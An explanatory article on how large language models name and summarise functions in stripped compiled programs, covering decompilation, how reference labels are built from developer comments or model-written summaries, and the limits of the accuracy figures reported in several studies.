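# Labelling stripped binary functions with large language models: methods, accuracy and security uses

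## What compilation removes and what a label tries to restore

Software reverse engineering means working out what a program does and how it works without its source code. Programmers write source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. The file that holds those instructions is called a binary. Security analysts who examine malware, a router's built-in software or a commercial application often have only the binary.

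Source code consists largely of functions, blocks of code that each do one job and that other parts of the program can call by name. Publishers usually remove those names before they release a program. The result is a stripped binary, a compiled program without function names or debugging information (the records that link machine code to its source lines and names). An analyst who opens one may find hundreds of functions, each identified only by an address, and has to label them. A label is a function name or a short natural-language summary that describes what a function does.

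Large language models (LLMs) can now write such labels. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces the research back to experiments in 2022 and counts 48 peer-reviewed papers up to July 2026. How good a label can be depends first on what the machine code still contains, as a very small function shows.

### From source code to pseudocode

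Suppose a programmer writes this in C:

```c
/* Find the number of separators in a CSV row. */
int count_commas(const char *row)
{
    int commas = 0;
    while (*row != '\0') {
        if (*row == ',')
            commas++;
        row++;
    }
    return commas;
}
```

CSV stands for comma-separated values, a plain-text format for tables in which each line is a row and commas separate the fields. The comment gives the reason the function exists. The name describes the operation, and the word `row` in it also suggests a table. The type `const char *` indicates that the function takes text and leaves it unchanged.

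*Reforge* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes compilation as a chain of stages, each of which discards information that people need but execution does not. The compiler removes the comment first, before it translates the code. The variable names `row` and `commas` become registers or memory locations. The types leave only indirect traces, such as an instruction that reads one byte at a time.

The function's own name lasts longer, because the compiler puts it in a symbol table, a list of each symbol's name, type and location. If the programmer asks for debugging information, the compiler also adds records, often in the DWARF format, that give each function's source name, declaration location and address range. A debugger can use those records to match an address in the binary to the line of `count_commas` it came from.

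Stripping removes function names and debugging information from a binary. The manual page for the standard Linux tool, GNU *strip(1)*, describes how to save the debugging information in a separate file and distribute only the stripped program, so a publisher may well keep the names that an outside analyst lacks. Publishers strip binaries to save space and protect their intellectual property, as Al-Kaswan, Sawant and colleagues (2023) note in *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled Binaries*. Malware authors do it to resist analysis.

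Only a short run of instructions remains of `count_commas`. They load a byte, stop if it is zero, compare it with 0x2C, add one to a counter if the two match, and move on to the next byte. 0x2C is hexadecimal for 44, the code for a comma in ordinary text.

Few analysts want to read raw instructions all day, so they use a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code into C-like text. Ghidra, free software from the US National Security Agency, includes one, and so does the commercial package IDA Pro. The text a decompiler produces is pseudocode. For the stripped function it might look like this:

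```c
long long sub_401C40(long long a1)
{
    int v2 = 0;
    while (*(_BYTE *)a1) {
        if (*(_BYTE *)a1 == 0x2C)
            ++v2;
        ++a1;
    }
    return v2;
}
```

`sub_401C40` is a placeholder that the decompiler builds from the function's address. `a1` is the first argument and `v2` is a local variable. The decompiler has treated the argument as a plain number, which the code uses as a memory address. On a function this small, a good decompiler may infer that `a1` points to text and may print the constant as a comma, but it cannot recover the name `row` or the comment.

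Most real functions keep fewer clues to their purpose than `count_commas`, which still contains 0x2C. Al-Kaswan and colleagues give the example of `rtp_sess_ssrc`, a one-line function that returns a sender's identifier from a data structure for internet audio and video. Its pseudocode reads four bytes at offset 4 from an unnamed argument. Before stripping, an analyst can still see from the function name that it involves RTP, a streaming protocol. After stripping, the name is `FUN_00100d30`, and nothing in the body connects the function with streaming.

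Pseudocode can also be wrong. Dramko, Lacomis and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of C Decompiler Fidelity Issues*, compared 235 decompiled functions from four decompilers with their originals and sorted the defects, beyond missing names and types, into 52 kinds. In one case, the source fills in four named fields of a structure and returns nothing, but the decompiled version writes to offsets 0, 8, 16 and 24 and returns a value. A person or a model that labels a function from pseudocode inherits such errors.

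### When the function itself disappears

So far the compiler has kept the shape of the function, but whether it does so depends on the optimisation level, a setting from O0 to O3 that controls how far the compiler rearranges code for speed. *Options That Control Optimization*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used free compiler GCC, describes the aim of O0 as quick compilation and code that behaves in a debugger as a reader of the source would expect.

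From O1 upwards, GCC considers inlining a function, or merging it into its caller, if the function has only one caller and the programmer has declared it `static`, which keeps it private to one source file. GCC then produces no separate machine code for the merged function. If `count_commas` were `static` and only a row-reading function called it, the comma loop could end up inside that larger function. The analyst would then have no separate `count_commas` function to label.

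At O2, GCC also looks for functions with equivalent bodies and can replace one with another. If the same program had a function `count_thousands_marks`, which counts the commas in a figure such as 1,250,000, its loop would be identical, and the compiler might keep a single block of machine code for both functions. That block would then have two names in the source and two purposes, and neither name would be the only correct one.

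Optimisation also changes loops. GCC can vectorise them so that one instruction handles several items at once, and a counting loop over a buffer of known length may become wide comparisons and additions that look little like the source. Optimisation can also leave fewer functions to test, which is a problem for benchmarks. In Koller and Schmidt's set of 15 small C programs, the number fell from 220 at the lowest optimisation level to 132 at the highest.

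### Behaviour and purpose

Al-Kaswan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, divide the content of source code into two channels. The algorithmic channel specifies what the machine executes. The natural-language channel consists of the names, comments and layout that help people understand the code. Compilation keeps the first in altered form and destroys most of the second. A related distinction that matters for labels is between a function's behaviour, which is the computation it performs on its inputs, and its purpose, which is the use its author had in mind. The binary contains the behaviour of `count_commas`, but nothing in the function shows that its author was thinking of CSV files.

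An analyst can check every part of the label "counts the commas in a string" against the pseudocode, which shows the loop, the comparison with 0x2C, the zero byte that ends the text, and the returned counter. This requires a small inference, since 0x2C is a comma only if the bytes are text, and in other data it could be the number 44. The inference is safe because C programs conventionally end text with a zero byte.

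The label "counts CSV fields" is close to the comment, and someone with the source code might well judge it the better answer. But the same loop could count commas in a list of options, a number with thousands separators or an English sentence. The label is also off by one. *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files* (Shafranovich, 2005) defines a row as one field followed by any number of further fields, each preceded by a comma, so the row `a,b,c` has two commas and three fields.

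The author's comment is also flawed. The specification allows commas inside double-quoted fields, so the row `"Smith, Anna",42` has one separator, but `count_commas` returns 2. The comment describes what the programmer wanted, while the code does something slightly different. Security analysts look for this kind of discrepancy, and a label that repeated the comment would hide it.

Purpose still matters, because finding unintended behaviour requires first understanding what the program was meant to do, as Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decompiling the Synergy*. The evidence for a function's purpose is often elsewhere in the binary. If the only caller of `sub_401C40` prints "malformed CSV row" when the count doesn't match the expected number, then "counts the commas in a CSV row" is a well-supported label. An analyst or model that sees only the function doesn't have that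 evidence.

Constants can also reveal what a function does. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) describes a participant who found no obvious clues in a short function until he noticed that it filled in the values 0 to 51. That suggested a deck of cards, and a variable named `hold` suggested poker. He was working on a card-game exercise, which made the function easier to identify.

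The label "processes a string" may be true of a function, but it would also be true of many others in the same program, so it doesn't help an analyst decide whether to open this one. Checking the label against the code won't reveal this problem, because the label contains no error. Respondents to a survey by Basque and colleagues complained, among other things, that LLM explanations were generic or superficial.

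### Names and summaries

Researchers treat the two forms of label as separate tasks. *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines function name recovery as replacing a placeholder with a descriptive name, for instance `sub_401B20` with `handle_options`. Binary code summarisation briefly describes the function in ordinary language.

A name has to be short, and it appears wherever the program calls the function, so it can also make the calling functions easier to understand. For example, the pseudocode for the row reader might contain the test `if (sub_401C40(v7) != 6)`, whose purpose is unclear. Once the analyst has renamed the function, the line reads `if (count_commas(v7) != 6)`, and a reader can guess that the program expects seven items on a line. A wrong name can likewise mislead readers wherever it appears.

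However, a summary can include conditions that don't fit in a name. For example, "counts the bytes equal to 0x2C in a zero-terminated string, with no special treatment of quotation marks" gives the analyst both the behaviour and the possible flaw. Al-Kaswan and colleagues argue that function and variable names alone don't describe code adequately, and that analysts need summaries for a higher-level view. Their model BinT5 summarised the streaming function above as "Get the source for an RTP/RTCP Socket". This is helpful, but the model wrote it from pseudocode that still had the name `rtp_sess_ssrc` at the top. Names are easier to collect for research than summaries, because every function in C source has a name but many have no comment.

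### Why analysts need labels, and what labelling costs

Malware analysts want to know which part of a program contacts a server, encrypts files or checks whether somebody is watching it. A participant in a study by Votipka and colleagues was analysing a botnet program when he saw the addresses of several well-known websites next to network calls. He concluded that the function tested for an internet connection, and this label let him move on.

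Running firmware, the software inside devices such as routers and cameras, is often awkward. Another participant relied heavily on reading the code because his binary came from a cheap camera and setting up an emulator would have taken time. People who look for flaws in closed-source software need to find the functions that handle outside input. When one participant saw the name `httpd_ipc_init` in router firmware, he recognised at once that the program might accept messages from other processes, which gave an attacker more ways to attack it. In a stripped binary, he would have had to work that out from the code.

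*SoK* (2026), a review of 246 papers on machine learning for binary analysis, adds checks on the software supply chain and on whether a security patch is present. It concludes that binary analysis still relies heavily on human experts, because existing tools produce incomplete, ambiguous evidence and because names, types and design intent may be permanently lost.

Votipka and colleagues give the closest view of how those experts work, having asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to repeat a recent job on a shared screen. The participants began with an overview of the program, often from its text strings and calls to system functions. They then scanned the parts that looked promising and tested specific ideas, usually by running the code, and used what they learned to scan again. Fourteen of the 16 renamed variables, 14 took notes and 8 reconstructed data structures. One participant saw a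 call to a function identified only by its address, 40F880, and said "I'll just rename this to read file", after which he could understand every call to it.

The original jobs had taken several hours to several weeks. Votipka and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people needed an average of 39 minutes to answer common malware questions about decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines. In *RE-mind* (2022), 72 novices and experts spent a total of 16,325 minutes on two unknown binaries, nearly four hours per person.

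None of these figures measures labelling separately. Al-Kaswan and colleagues write that much of the effort in reverse engineering goes into labelling functions. The observations fit that, but Votipka and colleagues counted how many people renamed things, not how long it took them. Labelling takes effort because a function's meaning depends on the functions it calls and on those that call it, so an analyst labels a little, rereads, and corrects. `count_commas` calls no other function and takes a minute to label. The row reader makes little sense until somebody has labelled `count_commas`, and the function that calls the row reader makes little sense until somebody has labelled the row reader. Analysts cope by leaving most of the program unread. To choose what to read, they need some idea of what each function does before they have studied it.

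### Where language models come in

An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text and source code to continue the text a user supplies, called the prompt. For labelling, the prompt typically contains a function's pseudocode and a request for a name or a summary. General-purpose models such as GPT or Claude can do this without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Al-Kaswan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to make BinT5.

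The method works because the training data contains many functions that still have their names and comments, so a model can connect a loop that counts 0x2C bytes (commas) with the words programmers use for such loops. The same data can also cause errors. CSV files are a common reason to count commas, so a model may well propose "counts CSV fields" with no evidence in the binary, and that label will be worded as confidently as one the code supports.

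Practitioners already use LLMs in this way. Basque and colleagues surveyed 153 people in 2024 and 2025, and 63.7% reported using LLMs to summarise functions and 23.3% to rename them. When asked what they gave the model, 59% said decompiled code and 28% said machine code. The survey included only people who had tried LLMs for reverse engineering. Of these, 43.1% were students, and the researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts. The results therefore indicate how people use these tools, but they are a poor guide to how many analysts use them.

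## Writing reference labels from source code when comments are missing

To train a model to describe binary functions, researchers need examples that pair a function's pseudocode with a correct description. To test the model, they need pairs it has not seen. The description treated as correct in the test is called the reference label.

Good descriptions of functions are much scarcer than function names. In *Cross-modal Retrieval Models for Stripped Binary Analysis*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2025) note that reverse-engineering experts would write the best descriptions but would cost too much for a large dataset. Researchers therefore start from open-source programs, where a programmer may already have explained the code and a language model can read the source.

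### Linking a stripped function to its source

The researcher compiles a program with debugging information, moves that information to a separate file and strips the program. A decompiler then works on the stripped copy, as it would on a program obtained without source code. Stripping doesn't change the addresses of the machine code, so the saved debugging information still shows which source line each instruction came from.

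In *1-to-1 or 1-to-n?*, Jia, Fan and colleagues (2021) turn those records into pairs of source and binary functions. They list the source line for each instruction address, the source function that contains each line, and the binary function that contains each address. Their program then uses these lists to match the source function and binary function for each address. If every instruction in `sub_401C40` maps to a line in `count_commas`, the two functions are a pair, and a description of `count_commas` can serve as the label for `sub_401C40`.

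Inlining breaks the one-to-one match between source and binary functions. Jia and colleagues describe a vulnerable Linux function, `scm_send`, that the compiler merged into its caller, `netlink_sendmsg`. `scm_send` had itself absorbed `scm_set_cred`, so one binary function contained code from at least three source functions. A description based on the source text of `netlink_sendmsg` might mention the call to `scm_send` only briefly, or omit it, even though the binary function contains all of `scm_send`'s instructions.

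Binary functions in optimised code often combine several source functions. *N2NMatcher* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of mapping to 3,024 binaries and found that fewer than 1% of binary functions did this at O0, but more than 60% did at O3. Those programs used link-time optimisation, which lets the compiler merge functions from different source files. However, the 2021 study, which covered a wider range of programs, also found that inlining could reach nearly 70%. Koller and Schmidt put each match through eight checks and rated 87.2% of eligible functions as high-confidence at the lowest optimisation level and 65.9% at the highest.

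### Comments as labels

Al-Kaswan and colleagues trained BinT5 (2023) on programmers' own comments. They started with BinSwarm, an existing collection of C projects from GitHub that matched each function's Ghidra pseudocode to its source code, and took the comment directly above each function.

C has no single standard for comments, so they needed rules to find the part that describes the function. From a one-line comment they kept the first sentence. In longer comments they looked for markers:

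- after `@brief` or `@purpose`, they took the next sentence;
- after "Description:", they also took the next sentence;
- before `@param`, which introduces an argument, they took the preceding sentence.

For `rcc_set_mco`, a function in the firmware of a hardware debugging tool, the rules keep "Select the source of Microcontroller Clock Output" and drop the notes that follow about pins and target devices. Al-Kaswan and colleagues then discarded summaries that were very short, very long or not in English, and those that contained web links, file paths or reminders such as "FIXME".

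Of 2.1 million functions, 1.5 million had no comment. The filtering rules left 214,587 pairs, about one function in ten. When the researchers dropped the filters and always took the first sentence of the comment, they collected about 480,000 pairs, but the model's BLEU-4 score on decompiled code fell from 58.82 to 33.26. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of the drop may come from noisier reference labels in the test, since even a good summary scores badly when compared with a bad comment.

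All of those figures are for pseudocode that still had its function names. Stripped binaries were much harder. In an unstripped program, a researcher can match a decompiled function to its source by name. Stripping removes that name, and Ghidra also has to infer where functions begin and end. Optimised code makes this harder, because compilers merge functions and replace some calls with plain jumps. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tried Jima, a tool built to find function boundaries, but it made no measurable difference. BinSwarm supplied 415,000 matched stripped functions, of which 14,245 had a usable comment. Many of these were damaged, because Ghidra had failed to follow the control flow and cut them off after a few instructions.

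BinT5 scored 11.26 on stripped code, and its paper describes most of the summaries as unusable. To measure the effect of missing names, a separate test used properly decompiled functions with the names replaced by placeholders. The model scored 44.21 on this "demi-stripped" code. Missing names therefore account for about 15 points of the loss, and the paper attributes most of the remaining 33 to faulty decompilation. But the stripped model also had only about a fifteenth as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the decompiler's share.

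Even the better scores should be read with some caution. Nearly half of the summaries for unstripped code matched the developer's comment word for word, partly because open-source projects copy functions from one another. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, the score fell from 58.82 to 42.48. They examined 25 of the highest-scoring remaining summaries, and all had close counterparts in the training data. They also had no way to check how well each comment matched its code. The comment on `count_commas`, which says the function counts separators and doesn't mention quotation marks, would have passed all their filters.

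### How FoC replaces the comments

In *FoC*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the missing descriptions for cryptographic code. Analysts often need to identify such code, for instance to learn how malware encrypts its data or whether an old product relies on a weak cipher. Existing tools mostly search for constants from known algorithms, and they fail if an algorithm has no such constants or somebody has altered them.

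The researchers collected 14 C projects, including OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypted communication. They compiled the projects with two compilers, at four optimisation levels and for six processor architectures, producing 1,336 binaries with about 2.2 million functions. They stripped the binaries, decompiled them with IDA Pro, and used DWARF records and addresses to link each function to its source. Several of the projects are offshoots of OpenSSL and share code with it, so the researchers put OpenSSL and all its offshoots in the training set. They used four other projects, including wolfSSL and Libsodium, as the test set.

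Fewer than 20% of the functions had a comment, and many of the comments made poor labels. Shang and colleagues single out three defects:

- **No description.** One comment records only that the function had another name until version 0.9.5a of OpenSSL.
- **Indirect description.** Another calls its function the old interface for getting the same thing as `SSL_get_ciphers`, which helps only a reader who knows that function.
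- **Redundant detail.** A third explains at length how an array can represent a polynomial before it reaches the operation that the function performs.

So they asked ChatGPT to write a new comment for every function, one that was accurate and precise and would help a reader understand the code. The prompt contained the function's source code, file path and project name, along with the developer's comment if there was one. ChatGPT could draw on that comment but not copy it. For the function whose original comment contained only a former name, ChatGPT wrote "Retrieves a configuration section from the specified configuration object."

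The prompt also limited the answer to one sentence because a longer summary could include more details that the pseudocode doesn't contain, such as variable names and macro definitions (names that stand for constants or fragments of code). These details could bias a model trained on the summary. A single sentence is also easier to read and understand.

ChatGPT's one-sentence summaries could still be wrong, so the researchers added an automatic check. They compiled a list of 61 cryptographic terms, including algorithms such as AES and SHA-256 and modes of operation, which define how a cipher handles a long message. The list includes alternative spellings, so "triple-des" and "desede" both count as the class 3DES. The program searches the source code and the summary for these terms and accepts the summary only if it finds the same class in both. More than 85% of the summaries passed.

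Shang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's version with the developer's comment where one existed. The two scored 43.55% on ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The researchers call this a high degree of consistency, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. ChatGPT was given the developer's comment, which would produce some shared wording regardless of accuracy. The score also covers only the minority of functions with comments, and the researchers had just rejected those comments as unreliable.

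### Labels that the binary cannot support

The keyword check tests only whether a label contains the right cipher terms. Despite its name, OpenSSL's `DES_cfb_encrypt` can encrypt or decrypt, depending on an argument, and its label describes both. A label that mentioned only encryption or misdescribed the return value would still pass if it contained the words DES and CFB. The check doesn't work for functions that don't involve a cipher, such as one that reads a configuration file. Shang and colleagues accept that label quality depends largely on the model that writes the labels, and they leave better labels for general code to future work.

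A more basic problem is that ChatGPT is given source code, which contains far more information than the binary. Shang and colleagues present one label as an improvement on a developer's comment, but it describes the function as reducing a polynomial and "stores the result in r", where `r` is a variable name found only in the source. The one-sentence limit was meant to keep such names out, but it restricts only the length of a label.

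A labeller given the source of `count_commas`, its comment and a file path such as `csv/reader.c` would reasonably write "Counts the separators in a CSV row." That is true of the source, except that commas inside quotation marks are not separators, but nothing in the function's machine code points to CSV. If this label goes into the training set, the model learns to link comma counting with CSV files, even in unrelated programs. If it goes into the test set, a model that guesses CSV scores higher than one that answers "counts the commas in a string", which is what the machine code supports.

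How often this happens depends on the code. Chen and colleagues illustrate the loss with `xtea_encode`, which encrypts data with the XTEA cipher, and argue that a reader cannot deduce its cryptographic role from the binary function alone. That seems too strong, because the source repeatedly adds the constant 0x9E3779B9, a well-known feature of XTEA and its relatives, and the decompiler prints this as subtracting 1640531527, which is equivalent in 32-bit arithmetic. An analyst who recognises the number has a good clue, though not proof, because some ordinary hash functions use it too.

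Chen and colleagues did have people check their labels, which a language model wrote in much the same way. A reverse engineer with eight years' experience and two graduate students each judged 100 labels and rated 90.3% of them correct on average, or 97.6% counting partly correct ones. This is good evidence that the model can describe source code. But the evaluators saw the source function and the same background information as the model, so their ratings don't measure how much of each label an analyst could work out from the binary. To measure that, the evaluators would have needed to see only the pseudocode.

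### Training and testing on machine-written labels

Shang and colleagues used their labels to train FoC-BinLLM, a model that reads the pseudocode of a stripped function and writes a name and a summary. They started from CodeT5+, a source-code model with 220 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and trained it to produce the original function name and ChatGPT's summary sentence. They also trained it to represent a function's source and its pseudocode by similar lists of numbers, so that it could apply what it had already learned about source code to decompiled code. They left the part that writes text unchanged and trained mainly the part that reads code.

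On the four test projects, the small model came out ahead of much larger ones:

| Model | ROUGE-L against ChatGPT's labels |
|---|---|
| FoC-BinLLM | 41.34% |
| Mixtral, an open model | 40.06% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 36.07% |
| BinT5 | 13.98% |

The main claim in *FoC* is a 14.61% relative improvement over ChatGPT, or about five points. FoC-BinLLM leads Mixtral by little more than one point, but it takes 0.15 seconds per function, compared with nine seconds for Mixtral.

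These scores depend on both how well a model understands the function and how closely its wording matches the labeller's. FoC-BinLLM was trained on more than two million functions with labels in ChatGPT's style, while BinT5 had learned to write like C programmers. Shang and colleagues attribute BinT5's poor result to the complexity of cryptographic code, which may be partly right, but the difference in style would also lower its score. ChatGPT was tested against its own reference labels, which it had written with the source in view and then had to reproduce from pseudocode.

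Another experiment in *FoC* avoids the problem by using human labels. The researchers inspected four binaries and marked 70 occurrences of cryptographic algorithms, then searched FoC-BinLLM's summaries for the algorithms' names. The model correctly identified 46, with five false alarms. Signsrch, the best of the conventional tools, found 21 with no false alarms. These results are better evidence than the ROUGE-L score that the model recognises cryptographic code, but they are little help in judging the rest of each summary.

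The researchers also tried the model on splinter, an open-source trojan (malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer). It correctly gave the name `ssl_init` to a function that prepares an encrypted connection. For `mbedtls_ssl_write`, which sends data over that connection, it proposed `ssl_check_ctr_renegotiate`, and its summary described a check on the handshake, the exchange that sets up the connection. Shang and colleagues think the summary still reflects the function's purpose, but an analyst looking for where the trojan sends data could easily miss the function. The researchers suggest such errors may arise because the model processes each function without the functions around it.

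Machine-written labels are now common. A 2025 study by Shang and colleagues uses ChatGPT summaries as references. *C-ing Clearly* (2025) prefers summaries by language models because developers' comments can be terse and tied to implementation details. It cites MalS, a dataset for which language models summarised malware source code.

The labels can also be further removed from human judgement. *CLAP* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to explain source code because the model couldn't understand assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions. To save money, the researchers trained a smaller model on those explanations and used it to write many more. Any habitual error in GPT-3.5's explanations could pass to the smaller model, and then to the model that learned to read assembly. If a test's reference labels came from the same line of models, that error would be marked correct.

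Having a language model check the labels helps catch obvious mistakes, but Chen and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3, to write and grade them. The model graded each label from A to D, and the researchers kept the As and Bs. If DeepSeek-V3 misreads a piece of code when writing its label, it may misread the code in the same way when grading the label.

Careful human revision takes a lot of time. *BinXSight* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to draft reference summaries of whole programs from each project's README and source comments. One expert then corrected and extended the drafts and two others checked them, until all three agreed that the summaries covered what the programs do. The work took 336 person-hours, which is feasible for a modest test set but not for the millions of examples that a training set needs. Revision also doesn't close the gap between source and binary, because the drafts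 are still based on documents that an analyst of a stripped program wouldn't have.

### What a summary cannot show about a patch

Security fixes are often small. Suppose a function that reads a CSV row copies each field into a fixed-size buffer without checking the field's length. A field longer than the buffer would overwrite adjacent memory, which an attacker might be able to exploit. The programmer fixes the flaw by adding one line that rejects fields above a certain length. The summary "Reads the fields of a CSV row into memory" is correct both before and after the fix.

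An analyst cannot tell from the label whether a router contains the fixed version. A model trained on one-sentence summaries is unlikely to mention the line that the fix added, because the two versions would usually have had much the same label in training. Shang and colleagues regard this insensitivity to small changes as inherent in models that generate text.

To address this, the researchers built a separate model, FoC-Sim, which compares functions without describing them. It converts each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar functions. The embedding combines three kinds of information. FoC-BinLLM's reading component supplies a representation of the pseudocode. Another network processes the control-flow graph, a map of the function's blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. The third kind consists of simple counts, such as the number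 of calls, and any cryptographic keywords that remain in the pseudocode.

FoC-Sim was trained on pairs of functions with the same name from the same file and project, for example one copy compiled for a desktop processor and one for a phone. It learned to give the members of a pair similar embeddings and to keep other functions further apart. In each test, the researchers gave it a function and had it search a pool of one matching version and 100 other functions. The matching version could differ in compiler, optimisation level and processor. FoC-Sim ranked the right function first in 91.0% of searches in cryptographic code, against 39.1% for the best earlier method. Without the representation from FoC-BinLLM, the figure fell to 72.4%, so the work on summaries also improved the comparison of code. Searching a real program is harder than this test because it can contain thousands of functions.

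To study patches, the researchers compiled the vulnerable and fixed versions of functions affected by 16 known vulnerabilities. They then took cryptographic libraries from NETGEAR, TP-Link and Xiaomi firmware. In the first of two tests, they searched each library for the vulnerable function and counted a success if it was among the ten closest matches. FoC-Sim succeeded in 578 of 608 cases (95%) across the three manufacturers.

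They then asked which version the function in the firmware resembled more. If *f* is the embedding of that function, *v* that of the vulnerable version and *p* that of the fixed one, FoC-Sim judges the function vulnerable when

similarity(*f*, *v*) > similarity(*f*, *p*).

FoC-Sim judged 501 of the 608 cases correctly, or 82%. A one-line change alters the pseudocode, and often the control-flow graph, so it can shift the embedding even where the summary would stay the same. But FoC-Sim wasn't specifically trained to separate fixed functions from vulnerable ones, and its results vary widely from one flaw to another. It was right in all 57 cases for one OpenSSL vulnerability, but in only 6 of 35 for one in the mbedTLS library, which is far worse than chance.

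A larger gap is that the test included only functions counted as vulnerable, based on the library's version number. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, so the 82% doesn't measure how often FoC-Sim would raise a false alarm on firmware that had already been fixed. Manufacturers can also add a fix without changing the version number, so some of the "vulnerable" functions may have been safe.

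The search also failed for Libgcrypt, another cryptographic library, where it found none of 14 vulnerable functions. FoC-Sim can find only functions that resemble one already in the collection, and the researchers discovered that their collection held only one of several very different versions of the vulnerable function.

### Searching a binary in ordinary language

Analysts sometimes start with a question, such as where a program encodes data before sending it, rather than a known function to compare. BinSeek, the search system by Chen and colleagues, takes a plain-language description and returns the functions in a binary that fit it best.

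To build the training set, the researchers applied FoC's method to code of every kind. They compiled 10,555 open-source projects, obtained about 184 million decompiled functions, and could link 58% of them to source code. For each function, DeepSeek-V3 received the whole source file, its path, and the project's name and version, and wrote a one-sentence description. The researchers then removed very short functions, low-scoring labels and near-duplicates, leaving almost 107 million pairs.

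BinSeek first uses a small model with 0.3 billion parameters to turn the query and every function into embeddings and select the ten functions closest to the query. A second model then examines those ten in more detail and ranks them. For each function, its input also includes up to five of the functions that function calls, with priority given to those with the most readable clues, such as text strings or names that survived stripping. This extra context raised the share of correct first choices in the ranking step by about eight percentage points.

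Chen and colleagues tested the system with 400 queries, each against a pool of 10,000 functions. It ranked the correct function first for 76.75% of queries and in the top three for 84.5%. A pair of general-purpose models more than ten times as large ranked it first for 73.75% and took about twelve times as long.

However, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote the test queries, working from the target function's source code and using the same style as the training labels. An analyst has no source code, words queries differently and may not know exactly what the function does. An analyst's query may also fit more than one function, whereas the researchers removed functions with nearly identical descriptions from each pool so that each query would have one right answer. The results therefore show that BinSeek can match a good description to its function, but it could well do worse with analysts' own queries.

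The added context should make some labels easier to recover by letting the system use evidence from outside the function. But BinSeek takes this context only from the functions that the target function calls. `count_commas` calls none, and its best clue, the message "malformed CSV row", is in its caller. Chen and colleagues list callers and longer call chains among the things their system leaves out.

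## Labelling a stripped function directly: what the model is shown and asked

An analyst who opens a router's firmware has the machine code, any text strings and library names that survived stripping, and a general-purpose model. The analyst has no source code, file path or developer's comment, all of which FoC's prompt could use. Published systems differ in which form of the code they give the model, what they ask it to write, and how much of the surrounding program they include.

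### Bytes, assembly or pseudocode

The raw bytes of `count_commas` are a short run of hexadecimal numbers, including 2C. A disassembler turns them into assembly, with one instruction per line, which shows the comparison with 0x2C and the jump back to the start of the loop. Intermediate code, which compilers and decompilers use internally, breaks each instruction into simpler steps that don't depend on the processor. Pseudocode is closest to the source code because it has an explicit loop and condition. It is also furthest from what the processor runs, and Hu and colleagues point out that it reflects the quirks of the decompiler that produced it.

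Jin, Larson and colleagues (2023) compared all four forms in *Binary Code Summarization*. They compiled 44 open-source projects for four processor architectures at four optimisation levels, and matched 557,664 binary functions to the comments developers wrote above the source code. They then had six general-purpose models summarise functions from this collection. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 2 and its code-trained relative, Code Llama. The study cost $11,418 in fees and used 873 hours of GPU time.

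To score a summary, the researchers converted it and the developer's comment into embeddings and measured their similarity on a scale from −1 to 1. They also calculated METEOR, an older score based on matching words. The averages were:

| What the models were given | Semantic similarity | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Source code without its comment | 0.474 | 0.167 |
| Pseudocode with original names | 0.449 | 0.141 |
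| Pseudocode from a stripped binary | 0.202 | 0.102 |
| Assembly | 0.188 | 0.066 |
| Intermediate code | 0.185 | 0.052 |
| Raw bytes | 0.118 | 0.023 |

Pseudocode scored highest among the forms an analyst can get without the source. But it beat assembly by only 0.014 on the main measure, while losing the names lowered the score by 0.247. Decompilation lowered scores only slightly when the names were kept. When Jin and colleagues replaced one kind of name at a time with placeholders, scores fell by 30.3% for function names, 30.0% for variable names and 19.5% for data types.

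The choice of decompiler also mattered more than the choice between pseudocode and assembly. On stripped binaries, summaries based on Hex-Rays, the decompiler in IDA Pro, scored 60.7% higher than those based on Ghidra and 19.8% higher than those based on angr, an open-source analysis toolkit. Overall, stripped pseudocode beat assembly by only about 7%, so bad pseudocode may well be worse than assembly. For example, one function in the study finds the first occurrence of one string inside another, but a model reported that it "halts the program execution when it encounters bad instruction data". This wording is close to a warning Ghidra prints when it cannot follow the code, which the model had mistaken for something the program does.

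Models given assembly or intermediate code tended to narrate the instructions. For a function that returns a string describing a parameter's type, a model given the assembly wrote that the function "compares a value with 0x75, performs a jump if above" and calculates an address. Raw bytes gave similar results, which surprised the researchers, who had expected descriptions of a sequence of numbers. They suspect that the models translated the bytes into something like assembly before summarising them. In the best case, a model given only the bytes worked out that a function checks whether a string begins with a slash or a period, which the developer's comment calls a test for an absolute pathname.

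A developer's comment usually gives a function's purpose, so labels that describe only its behaviour score lower. The lowest-scoring summary of stripped pseudocode, at −0.141, was for a function that returns the number of buckets in a hash table (a structure for looking up data quickly). The model wrote that the function returns the value stored 0x10 bytes after its argument, which is unhelpful but probably all that the function's body contains. The highest-scoring summary, at 0.763, mentions checking conditions, copying data and calling another function, which would fit many functions. Assembly's lower scores may therefore partly reflect more literal answers, although such answers would also be less useful to an analyst deciding what to read.

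The comparison between forms wasn't perfectly even either. One summary written from intermediate code mentions a call to `ssl3_get_cipher_by_id`, so the intermediate code apparently kept some names that the stripped pseudocode lacked, yet it still scored lower.

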